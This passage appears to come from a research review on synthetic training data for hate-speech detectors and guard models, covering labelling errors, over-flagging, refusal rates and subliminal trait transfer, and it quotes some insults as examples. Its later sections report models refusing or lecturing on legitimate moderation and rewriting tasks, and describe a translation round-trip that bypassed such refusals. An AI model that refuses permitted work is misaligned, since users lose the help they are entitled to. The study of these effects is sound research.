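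### From deleted text to sanitised text

Adding sanitised text to human text dilutes the abuse without removing it. The closest experiment did the reverse, using a filter that removed the least toxic 7.8% of C4. The filter deleted no abuse but raised every other document's share of the data by about 8%, and detection improved. Adding bland text might therefore make detection worse, especially if the developer does not train for longer to compensate. This inference calls for caution because question answering improved too. The deleted pages may simply have been poor training material, and some sanitised text, such as a careful summary, could be better.

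Replacing human text with sanitised text removes abusive examples from the corpus, as a filter does, but the loss is likely to be smaller and more even. A filter removes almost everything above its cut-off, including the most extreme abuse, whereas replacing 24% of the documents in the earlier calculation left more than three-quarters of each kind. Removing all the documents above a toxicity score of 0.5 lowered performance on the detection tests by less than 2%, so losing about a fifth of the harmful ones should lower it even less. This reasoning would fail for a corpus that was 90% synthetic, or for slurs so rare that there were only a few examples to begin with.

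Replacing harmful text could mislead a model in a way that deleting it cannot. If a chatbot turns a comment calling refugees vermin into "strong concerns about the hostel", a model trained on the new version learns that people in this situation express themselves mildly, whereas it would learn nothing from a deleted comment. It might then be worse at recognising hostility behind polite wording. But a rewritten page often still mentions the group that the original attacked, so rewriting should remove less text about minorities than filtering does. It would still remove some, since many of the paraphrases that Casula and colleagues collected left the group out.

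*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares deletion and replacement using very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. The researchers deleted those sentences in one version of the corpus, and in another had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. Deletion made the model clearly less biased but slightly less capable, whereas rewriting made it slightly more capable and reduced bias surprisingly little. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by as much as deleting the toxic ones but did not reduce bias as much. The comparison covers only bias and general performance, so it does not show which version would have produced a model better at recognising abuse.

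## Training detectors and guard models on model-written examples

Fine-tuning on labelled abuse could teach a model what it missed in pretraining, but language models now write many of the examples and assign many of the labels. Adding their text to human posts often helps a detector catch more hate but also causes more false alarms. Replacing the human posts with model-written text has sometimes ruined the detector. Detectors also tend to score higher on hate written by models than on hate written by people, so a test built from synthetic text can miss a detector's weakness on human-written hate.

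### Why developers use synthetic examples

Real hate speech is hard to collect and preserve. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) point out that it makes up a small part of what people post, and that abusive posts tend to disappear over time. A platform can also cut off access, as Twitter, now X, did when it changed its rules for automated data collection. Other researchers then cannot rebuild a dataset or repeat an experiment. Sharing saved copies raises privacy problems, and reading abuse for hours can distress the people who label it.

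Human datasets also cover some groups poorly. In HateXplain, a labelled collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least common for 2.7%, according to *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A language model can cheaply write as many examples about each group as a developer wants. Zhang and colleagues sent more than 1.2 million prompts to eight models for about $120 in fees and 40 hours of computing on their own hardware.

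### From a prompt to a trained detector

Developers typically start with some posts written by people. They fine-tune a language model on these posts, or put a few in a prompt, and have it generate similar ones. They then filter the output with a classifier, label the remaining texts, and train a new detector on them. Each step can cause distribution shift, a difference between the text a model is trained on and the text it processes in use.

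The first shift comes from the choice of generator. In the project by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to 12.3% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B to 99.2%. The three commercial models that did answer also wrote milder text, producing a fifth of all usable texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones. Nearly all the hate in the dataset therefore has the style of five small open models.

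Filtering can narrow the data further. The usual filter is a classifier trained on the original human posts, like the one Casula and colleagues applied to their paraphrases. It removes many mislabelled texts, but it is also likely to discard hate phrased in ways absent from those posts.

Labels can also be wrong, because a generated text does not always match the request that produced it. Developers often train on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, although hate is much rarer in the posts a detector screens in use. A detector trained on such a mix may overestimate how common hate is and flag too many harmless posts.

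### Replacing human posts

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, tested the effect of replacing human posts entirely with synthetic text. They used four datasets of English hate speech, one of toxic German comments and one of patronising language. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones. They had each copy generate about 40,000 new texts, then filtered these with the classifier that had done best on the original dataset.

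They then trained one classifier on human posts and another on synthetic text, and tested both on human posts. The scores below are macro-F1 (out of 100) for training sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts.

| Dataset | Synthetic toxic texts that passed the filter | Trained on human posts | Trained on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (tweets) | 4% | 92.6 | 75.7 |
| Founta (tweets) | 13% | 85.1 | 83.1 |
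| HatEval (tweets) | 55% | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | 57% | 84.4 | 40.3 |
| GermEval (German comments) | 13% | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Patronising language | 23% | 81.5 | 73.4 |

Only the losses on Davidson, Stormfront and patronising language were statistically significant. Even these results may overstate the value of the synthetic text, because the generator and the filter had apparently both been trained on the test posts.

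Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that a safety mechanism in GPT-3 kept it from writing new kinds of hate. That would fit the Davidson result, where the filter rejected 96% of the supposedly toxic texts, but not the Stormfront result. More than half of the imitation Stormfront posts passed the filter, the highest share of any dataset, but the classifier trained on them did worst. Evidently, text that a filter classifies as hateful can still be poor training material.

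Adding the synthetic texts to the human posts also failed to improve on the best score from human posts, except on the patronising language dataset. There, the score rose from 71.8 to 73.7 when the researchers added just enough synthetic examples to balance the two classes. This exception fits their suspicion, since a safety mechanism has less reason to block condescension than racial abuse.

### More hate caught, more false alarms

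Synthetic text might be more useful when a detector has to judge posts from an unfamiliar source. Pendzel, Wullach and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with five human-written datasets. They fine-tuned five existing detectors on four datasets and tested them on the fifth, rotating the datasets so that each served once as the test set. They then repeated the experiment with 240,000 extra examples, half of them hateful, from GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to imitate the human datasets.

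On average, the extra examples raised recall by 23.7% and lowered precision by 9.6%. Average F1 for the hateful class rose by 5.0%, but only because one detector, which had previously been trained on ToxiGen, improved by 27.8%. F1 for the other four fell by an average of 0.7%.

The class mix may explain part of this pattern, since half of the synthetic posts were hateful, compared with 11% to 40% of the posts in the human datasets. Pendzel and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text added variety, which improved recall, and some irrelevant or low-quality examples, which hurt precision. They consider this trade-off worthwhile because they regard missed hate as the more serious error. But lowering a detector's cut-off also raises recall and reduces precision, so higher recall alone is weak evidence that the detector has learned anything new.

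An extreme case shows how far this can go. The researchers also tried adding 240,000 ToxiGen statements instead of the GPT-2 text. On Stormfront, one detector's recall rose from 0.627 to 0.945 while its precision fell from 0.597 to 0.179. About 11% of the Stormfront posts are hateful, so the share of all posts that it flagged must have been roughly

0.11 × 0.945 / 0.179 = 0.58

With the ToxiGen statements added, the detector caught nearly all the hate by flagging more than half of the posts. Before they were added, it flagged 12% by the same calculation. Pendzel and colleagues think that ToxiGen differs more from the test posts than their own synthetic text does. Their own text may also have had an unfair advantage, since some of it may have imitated the test dataset.

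### Comparing generators

Models differ in how useful their examples are, as well as in how often they refuse. *ToxiLab* compared six open model families. When asked for hate speech, Mistral and Vicuna produced valid examples at least 85% of the time. Llama 2 and Bloom did so at most 10% of the time, and Gemma refused. The output was often repetitive, and blunter than real abuse.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on human-labelled harmful text and used its output to help train a small classifier. The classifier's F1 on hate speech was 0.608 with examples from the original Mistral and 0.628 with examples from GPT-4. Fine-tuning Mistral on hate speech alone lowered the score to between 0.540 and 0.590, while fine-tuning it for longer on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text raised the score to 0.672. Variety in the generator's training data seems to have mattered more than a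 close match to the task. The scores compare the generators only with each other, so they do not show whether any of them could replace human writers.

### Groups with few examples

Filling gaps in coverage may be the most natural use of synthetic text. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), started with 1,000 human posts and added up to 30,000 synthetic ones from six open models. In some versions, the prompt named the kind of group the post should be about. For comparison, they made 30,000 variants of the original posts by swapping in synonyms and by inserting, moving or deleting words at random.

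The table gives F1 for the hateful class, overall and for posts about four kinds of group. The Llama row shows one of the best synthetic versions.

| Training data | All posts | Origin | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human posts | .652 | .497 | .485 | .698 | .545 |
| With word edits | .714 | .582 | .601 | .799 | .589 |
| With text from Llama 3.1 8B | .701 | .578 | .589 | .774 | .620 |

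Both methods helped most where the original detector was weak. The word edits did at least as well as the language models for every kind of group except age, and much better on HateCheck. F1 for hate against Muslims rose from .147 to .546 with word edits, and to .419 at best with model-written text. Casula and Tonelli suggest that small edits make a detector more robust and that language models add noise. Edited posts also keep most of the wording of the original human posts.

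Two annotators checked 1,120 of the synthetic posts. Of the posts that made sense, 74% to 98% had the right label, depending on the model and method. But when the prompt named a kind of group, only 36% to 72% of the posts were about it. One post meant to be about age, for example, attacked white men for their race. A developer who asks a model for 1,000 posts about older people may therefore get several hundred about something else.

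Even text that made no sense improved the detector. The annotators judged none of the sampled output from one version of the T5 model to be realistic, yet adding that output raised the detector's F1 from .652 to .700, about as much as adding Llama's text did. Part of the benefit of synthetic data may therefore come from something other than learning how people express hate, such as longer training or a more even mix of classes. However, merely repeating the original posts until there were 31,000 brought no overall gain.

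Casula and Tonelli decided not to publish their synthetic posts, partly to keep crawlers from collecting them as training data for future language models. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz published theirs. Text written to train a detector can therefore end up in pretraining data without its filter and perhaps without its labels.

### Synthetic insults and detoxification

The most direct comparison of human and synthetic abuse comes from detoxification, a related task in which a model rewrites a rude sentence politely and so must find what is offensive. Pletenev and colleagues used ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions, and had models with refusals disabled turn the neutral versions back into toxic ones. This produced the narrow range of insults described earlier. They also made toxic versions of negative reviews from another dataset.

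They then fine-tuned BART-large, a small language model, on each set of pairs and tested it on toxic sentences that people had written. The joint score in the table, from 0 to 1, combines whether the rewrite is polite, keeps the meaning, and is fluent. The ranges cover five generators.

| Source of toxic sentences | Joint score | Meaning kept | Different insults in training data | Different insults left in rewrites |
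|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 | 0.634 | 390 | 34 |
| Models, from ParaDetox | 0.428–0.459 | 0.619–0.645 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Models, from negative reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 0.472–0.559 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

Models trained on synthetic text performed worse than models trained on human text in every comparison. The drop was 5% to 11% when the synthetic sentences came from ParaDetox and 25% to 33% when they came from reviews.

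Pletenev and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the narrow vocabulary is to blame. Qwen3 32B used 386 different insults in the reviews, almost as many as people did, and the resulting system scored 0.338. The largest Llama model used only 293 with ParaDetox, the fewest of all, but its system scored 0.451. These counts ignore how often each insult appears, so heavy repetition could still have done harm. The larger loss with reviews came mainly from changes in meaning, because adding insults to an already hostile text often distorted it. The reviews may also have differed in style from the test sentences.

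Language models are good at making text milder, so the polite half of a pair is easier to synthesise than the toxic half. Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wrote the toxic sentences and a model wrote the polite versions. Systems trained on those pairs did about as well as systems trained on fully human data.

### Human-trained detectors on model-written hate

Detectors trained on human posts mostly cope well with synthetic hate, even if training on synthetic hate prepares detectors poorly for human posts. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models and labelled them by hand. They ran eight widely used detectors on these texts and on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. All eight scored 0.12 to 0.24 higher in macro-F1 on the model-written texts.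 The table shows the four best.

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 only | GPT-4 only | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | .864 | .840 | .824 | .742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | .852 | .905 | .658 | .632 |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | .825 | .844 | .710 | .660 |
| Perspective API | .821 | .878 | .621 | .679 |

GPT-4 is the exception, because its texts were harder for every detector than GPT-3.5's, and Perspective API did worse on them than on human posts. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, for instance to praise a group emphatically, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% with GPT-3.5 to 46.3% with GPT-4, so much of its overall decline came from false alarms. GPT-4 also used a more varied vocabulary, so hate from newer models could be harder to detect, but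 one model is too few to establish a trend.

The gap between human and synthetic text has more than one possible cause. When Shen and colleagues mapped a sample of the texts by their features, the human posts were more scattered and overlapped with the machine-written ones. This suggests that model-written hate is a narrower and more typical version of what people write, which would make it easier to recognise. But the two sets were also labelled differently. Three specialists labelled the synthetic texts and agreed closely, whereas the human corpus's labels came from reducing more detailed ratings to yes or no, which may have left more doubtful cases.

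Recent results point to both explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of systems on the model-written texts from HateBench and on three human-written datasets. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a hate speech classifier, had an F1 score of 89.0 out of 100 on the model-written texts, compared with 81.6 on HateXplain, 78.1 on Davidson and 65.8 on Measuring Hate Speech. A large general-purpose model is probably familiar with ordinary social media posts, so at least part of the gap must come from the tests.

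Training on synthetic text can widen it. Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 of their model-written texts, balanced by group and label, and used them to fine-tune four detectors already trained on human posts.

| Detector | Change on HateBench | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT) | +11.4 | +1.5 | +5.4 | −1.0 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | +9.0 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |
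| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | +8.4 | −3.2 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | +2.4 | −6.2 | +1.3 |

Detectors gained an average of 8.3 points on model-written texts and less than half a point on human-written ones. The average across all four tests improved for every detector, which could hide that almost all of the improvement came from the model-written test.

Models with no previous training in the task gained far more. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 7 to 8 points on all four tests, both human and synthetic. Its pretraining data presumably contained plenty of abuse written by humans, and the synthetic examples may have taught it to separate abuse from acceptable text. That is encouraging for developers today, but it would be less so for a model pretrained on sanitised text.

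### What guard models train on

The guard models that screen chatbots depend even more on synthetic text. They need examples of dangerous answers, which safety-trained chatbots rarely write. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describes using 1.19 million training examples, a mix of human-labelled and synthetic data. Models wrote many of the prompts, including some pairs that match a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. The team generated unsafe answers with base models, which have not been trained to refuse.

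Other developers try to avoid depending on one model's style. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) lists 74 open models that generated training data for its guard. Results from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a detector on 10,000 examples about five groups, give this approach some support. The detector's average F1 was 72.4 when one model had written the examples and 76.4 when eight had. But many of the 74 models are successive versions of the same few, including nine from DeepSeek and nine from the GLM family, so they probably add less variety than 74 unrelated models would.

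*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that synthetic prompts tend to be grammatically uniform and unusually explicit, and that a guard may learn to detect these traits instead of the harm. For instance, if most unsafe training examples are polished and most safe ones are sloppy, the guard may learn to treat polished writing as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore base both safe and unsafe examples on the style of real prompts, keep some very short ones, and use a model to make some of the others less polished.

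*Libra* (2025), a guard model for Chinese, is trained first on about 240,000 synthetic examples for which two labelling models agreed, and then on harder, real-world human data. Its developers regard the synthetic examples as the easy cases. The model can therefore learn the basics from synthetic text before learning finer distinctions from real examples.

### Guard models on real and constructed tests

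Guard models do much better on prompts that researchers wrote as tests than on prompts from real users. Qwen's largest guard has an F1 of at least 97 (out of 100) on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two collections of dangerous requests. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, it scores 68.9 or 82.8, depending on whether it treats controversial prompts as unsafe or safe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores 99.0 on HarmBench and 53.8 on ToxicChat.

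This contrast involves more than the difference between human and synthetic text. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only unsafe requests, so a guard cannot lose points on them for false alarms. Qwen's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever setting did better on each test, and it drops to about 86 with either setting fixed.

None of these scores measures hate speech on its own. Qwen's policy groups it with insults, threats and some kinds of misinformation under "unethical acts". A guard model could improve in that category while getting worse at recognising racist abuse.

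Zhang and colleagues counted only Llama Guard 3's verdicts on hate. Its F1 was 85.5 on model-written texts, while on human posts it was 79.7 for HateXplain, 76.0 for Davidson and 56.2 for Measuring Hate Speech. Meta designed the guard for conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are outside its intended use. Platforms that use such a model to moderate comments should expect results closer to the lower figures.

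### How labelling errors spread

A student model trained on a teacher model's labels does not copy every error. Suppose a teacher wrongly labels one in ten harmless posts as hateful. If the errors are random, most similar posts will still have correct labels, so the student mostly learns the correct pattern. It may even become more accurate than its teacher. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers that matched those trained on human labels and outperformed the individual models that had labelled their training data.

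When a teacher model's errors all concern one kind of post, the student has no correct labels to offset them. If the teacher labels every use of a reclaimed slur as hateful, the student sees none labelled as friendly and learns to call them all hateful. The survey warns that synthetic data can carry over or amplify a model's biases in this way.

Developers often have several models vote on each label. If three models are each wrong on 10% of posts, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only

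3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of them. If all three make the same errors, voting changes nothing and the majority is still wrong on 10%.

Real labelling models seem to share many errors. Zhang and colleagues used six of them and counted a text as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. To choose that threshold, they tested the models on human-labelled posts from HateXplain. Each model caught between 76.0% and 97.9% of the hateful posts. If their misses had been unrelated, the vote would have caught about 99%, but it caught 91.8%. About a quarter of the posts the vote called hateful were not hateful according to the human labels. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes in the human labels, but a detector trained on the models' labels would still learn a different standard from the one people applied.

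The models' vote was much less reliable on disputed cases than on clear ones. Three people checked 400 of the synthetic texts. They were unanimous on 281, and the models' label matched theirs on 98.2% of those. The models matched the human majority on 87.0% of all 400 texts, but on only about 61% of the 119 on which the people disagreed. A student model would therefore learn the obvious cases well but be trained on unreliable labels for the subtle ones.

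Requiring models to agree unanimously on labels does not necessarily help. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) had three models mark the words that made a prompt unsafe and kept only the words all three marked. A guard trained on these labels was worse at identifying unsafe words on human-labelled tests than one trained with the paper's own synthetic method.

Errors are most likely to survive when the teacher and student models are related. Qwen's guard model is built on Qwen3, and other Qwen models voted on its labels. The team compared the votes with a small human-labelled set and found an F1 above 0.9. It then trained models on one half of the data to correct the labels in the other half, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This should remove many isolated mistakes, but a blind spot shared by the whole family would appear in both halves and remain uncorrected.

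### Human checks and "human" labels

Human checks on such datasets are often small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two students reviewed 128 items from a guard model's dataset. One agreed with every label and the other with all but one. Even if a random sample of 128 contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, or 23,000 labels in a dataset of a million. A sample that small may also contain no examples of a rare kind of abuse.

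Models carry out some evaluations that are described as human. Pletenev and colleagues report a "human evaluation" in which GPT-4.1 compared rewrites from their detoxification systems. It preferred the system trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that were not ties. The paper names GPT-4.1 as the judge, so readers can discount the result. It is harder to tell when paid annotators paste posts into a chatbot and submit its answers, which would put a model's judgements into a dataset that researchers treat as human-labelled.

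The problem is worst when it affects the test set. If a chatbot wrongly labels every reclaimed slur as hate in both the training posts and the test posts, a detector that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, so careful human labelling is still feasible. For HateBench, three of the researchers labelled 11,016 model outputs themselves. Two people read each output, and the third settled disagreements.

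## When a model knows the harm but refuses or flags too much

A model that is good at telling abuse from harmless text may still score poorly on a moderation test because it refuses to give a label or over-flags, marking harmless text as harmful. Researchers need to rule out both faults before they blame a low score on sanitised training text.

### An insult quoted in a news report

Suppose that, in a test, a model has to decide whether each of two texts is hate speech. One is a sentence from a news report: "A court fined a man for calling a Syrian family 'vermin' at a bus stop." The other is a reader's comment: "Syrians are vermin." The comment is hate speech, but the report only quotes an insult.

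| Model | News report | Comment | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands both texts | Harmless | Hateful | 2 of 2 |
| Refuses | No answer | No answer | 0 of 2 |
| Over-flags | Hateful | Hateful | 1 of 2 |
| Does not know that "vermin" is an insult | Harmless | Harmless | 1 of 2 |

The last two models get the same score, although only one lacks knowledge of the harm. That model labels the news report correctly because it doesn't recognise the word as harmful. Asking both models why the court fined the man would distinguish them, since only the over-flagging model could explain that he had compared people to pests.

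When a model refuses to label some posts, its score depends on how researchers count the refusals. If it labels 70 of 100 hateful posts as hateful and 5 as harmless, and refuses the other 25, its recall is 70% when researchers count refusals as errors, 93% when they leave them out, and 95% when they count them as flags.

Current models sometimes make the mistake in the news example. Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, mislabelled 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still described the words as objectionable, so it had detected the quotation and applied the wrong rule. It still labelled 84% of these cases correctly, compared with 15.6% for Perspective API in 2020.

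### Over-flagging since 2024

Early chatbots often over-flagged when they looked for implicit hate, which is hostility expressed without slurs or open insults. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three datasets. On two of them, Llama 2 and Mixtral had much higher recall than precision because they flagged many harmless texts. Some harmless texts combine a minority group with a sensitive topic, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". Harmless statements in the third dataset, ToxiGen, rarely do this, and the models did not over-flag there. GPT-3.5 was closer to balanced and, if anything, missed hate slightly more than it over-flagged.

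Offensive words explain only part of over-flagging. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that people had judged benign. It was more likely to flag comments with offensive terms, but about half of the comments it wrongly flagged had none, partly because most benign comments have none. GPT-3.5 Turbo even flagged the comment "Yes you are." Among the eleven models tested on news-site comments, larger commercial models generally over-flagged less than smaller commercial ones, and the same was true of open models.

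By 2025, most systems handled friendly mentions of minorities well. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) had seven systems score template sentences about 125 groups. For positive sentences without slurs, five systems gave average hate scores below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Perspective API and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. The systems disagreed sharply about positive sentences that used a slur to name the group. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them 0.018 to 0.142. Some of that gap comes from different rules about what counts as hate, since people also disagree about whether a slur makes a friendly sentence hateful.

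The four models Wang and Song tested in September 2026 did well on HateCheck overall, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) between 0.953 and 0.966. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Most of the gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group's name.

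Models can also miss hate because of the rule they apply. Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Across sentences that were identical except for the group named, it missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against other groups. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not reliably close this gap. That definition does not list immigrants, and with it in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful cases about immigrants that it had caught before. The definition only changed what the model counted as hate speech, since adding it to the prompt cannot have erased what the model had learned about hostility to immigrants.

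HateCheck's templates are much easier to judge than real social media posts, and some may have been in the models' training data because the templates have been public for years. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022. GPT-5.1 could catch a high share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision.

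Much of this could be due to how rare hate is. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, averaged across languages. Imagine a classifier that gets 95% of both hateful and harmless tweets right. Among 100,000 tweets, it would catch about 276 of the 290 hateful ones and wrongly flag 4,986 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be

276 / (276 + 4,986) = 0.05

So 19 out of 20 flags would be false alarms, although the classifier is about as accurate as the models on HateCheck. The conventional detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested also could not reliably decide whether a tweet was hateful, but they ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

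### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A platform can use a model's confidence to decide which labels human moderators should check, but only if that confidence is well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the models' confidence stayed within a narrow range however hard the dataset was. The percentages Mixtral gave for its confidence were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were more useful, though much less useful on the hardest set of implicit hate than on ToxiGen.

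Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence separates right from wrong answers. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash did this well, with an AUC of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance. MiniMax scored 0.778 and gave 84% of its wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, so a mistake it made about a quoted insult would probably not reach a human moderator.

### Refusals when the task is legitimate

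Most published refusal rates come from rewriting tasks, so they are only a rough guide to refusals in labelling. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive posts. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, counting as refusals answers that complied but added a moral lecture. The models refused disproportionately often when a post concerned nationality, religion or political ideology. On HateXplain, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained swear words.

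Im and colleagues cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating English posts into Chinese, having them rewritten in Chinese, and translating the results back into English. The model could evidently do the task already.

Some newer models rarely refuse. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had models edit social media posts, a few of them hateful, on contested topics. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89% of the posts in one dataset and 1.11% in another, while the newer gpt-5.6-luna refused less than 1% in both. In a labelling task, Fasching and Lelkes report that Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences containing slurs, but give no rate.

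### How these habits could spread

Labels are the most direct way for one model's excessive flagging to reach later models. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* reports that classifiers trained on labels from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 marked tweets in African-American English as hateful or abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English. Earlier detectors had the same bias, so the labelling models may have learned it from people.

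Models may also learn to refuse from chat transcripts on the web, if they train on many exchanges in which a chatbot declines to discuss a racist message. What else the model learns depends on the chatbot's reply. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent hateful messages to older chatbots and sorted a sample of the replies by hand. More than 70% of the sampled replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were counter-speech, which challenges the hateful claim, while Gemini Pro mostly blocked the exchange.

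A later model might even get better at recognising hateful language if it trains on transcripts that keep the hateful message and explain what is wrong with it. It learns much less about the harm from a bare "I can't help with this request", and could learn to refuse whenever similar words appear.

### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests even though they have had no safety post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests. The models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

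Leaked chatbot transcripts cannot be the only cause of the refusals. They could explain those of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which trained on data gathered after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the third model, LLaMA 1, trained on web text from before that date and still refused about half of the harmful requests. A comment below the post also gives a refusal rate of 13% for Pythia 12B, which trained on the Pile, another corpus older than ChatGPT.

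Chatbot transcripts in the training data may still affect how models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Qwen's and Gemma's often resembled a chatbot's. Kissane and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations linked to refusing. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work in LLaMA 1. These differences fit the transcript explanation, but LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable, which could explain them instead.

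Developers' choices could produce the same pattern. Commenters pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instructions with answers. The prompt also matters because it presented the exchange as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and people have long written about assistants who turn down improper requests. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often with replies that it did not understand or could not help.

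A fairer way to test the effect of chatbot transcripts would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the transcripts and one without. Even then, a rise in refusals would not show that the model had become worse at recognising harmful language, because refusing to help with a crime is a different task from labelling a racist post.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model's tendencies sometimes pass to another model through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on what remained. The student answered "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal than it did before fine-tuning.

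If over-flagging could spread like this, removing refusals and bad labels from a training set would not be enough to stop it. But the effect depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, the values that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. A plausible reason is that models with similar weights associate the same number patterns with the same preferences.

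Even with shared weights, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. A Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. At rank 32, the wolf's share also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instruction that had opened each conversation in training.

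Web text meets few of these conditions. It comes from many models and many people, and a new model usually starts pretraining from random weights and adjusts all of them. A developer who uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on its own output is at more risk. The question is not fully settled, because Cloud and colleagues found strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Also, Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which may spread differently from judgements about abuse.

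### Separating missing knowledge from withheld answers

Three tests can help show whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. They are most informative when researchers also run them on a similar model trained on unsanitised text.

| Test | If the knowledge is present | If the knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | Separates hateful from harmless texts | Separates them poorly |
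| Forced choice between two texts | Usually picks the hateful one | Picks close to chance |
| Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples | Improves quickly, even on unfamiliar slurs | Improves mainly on what the examples cover |

Probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, still work when a model refuses, because they read its activations rather than its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two points in a prompt. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations at the last word of the request resembled those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that follow the request, they resembled those for refused requests. This suggests that the model represented the request as harmless even though it refused.

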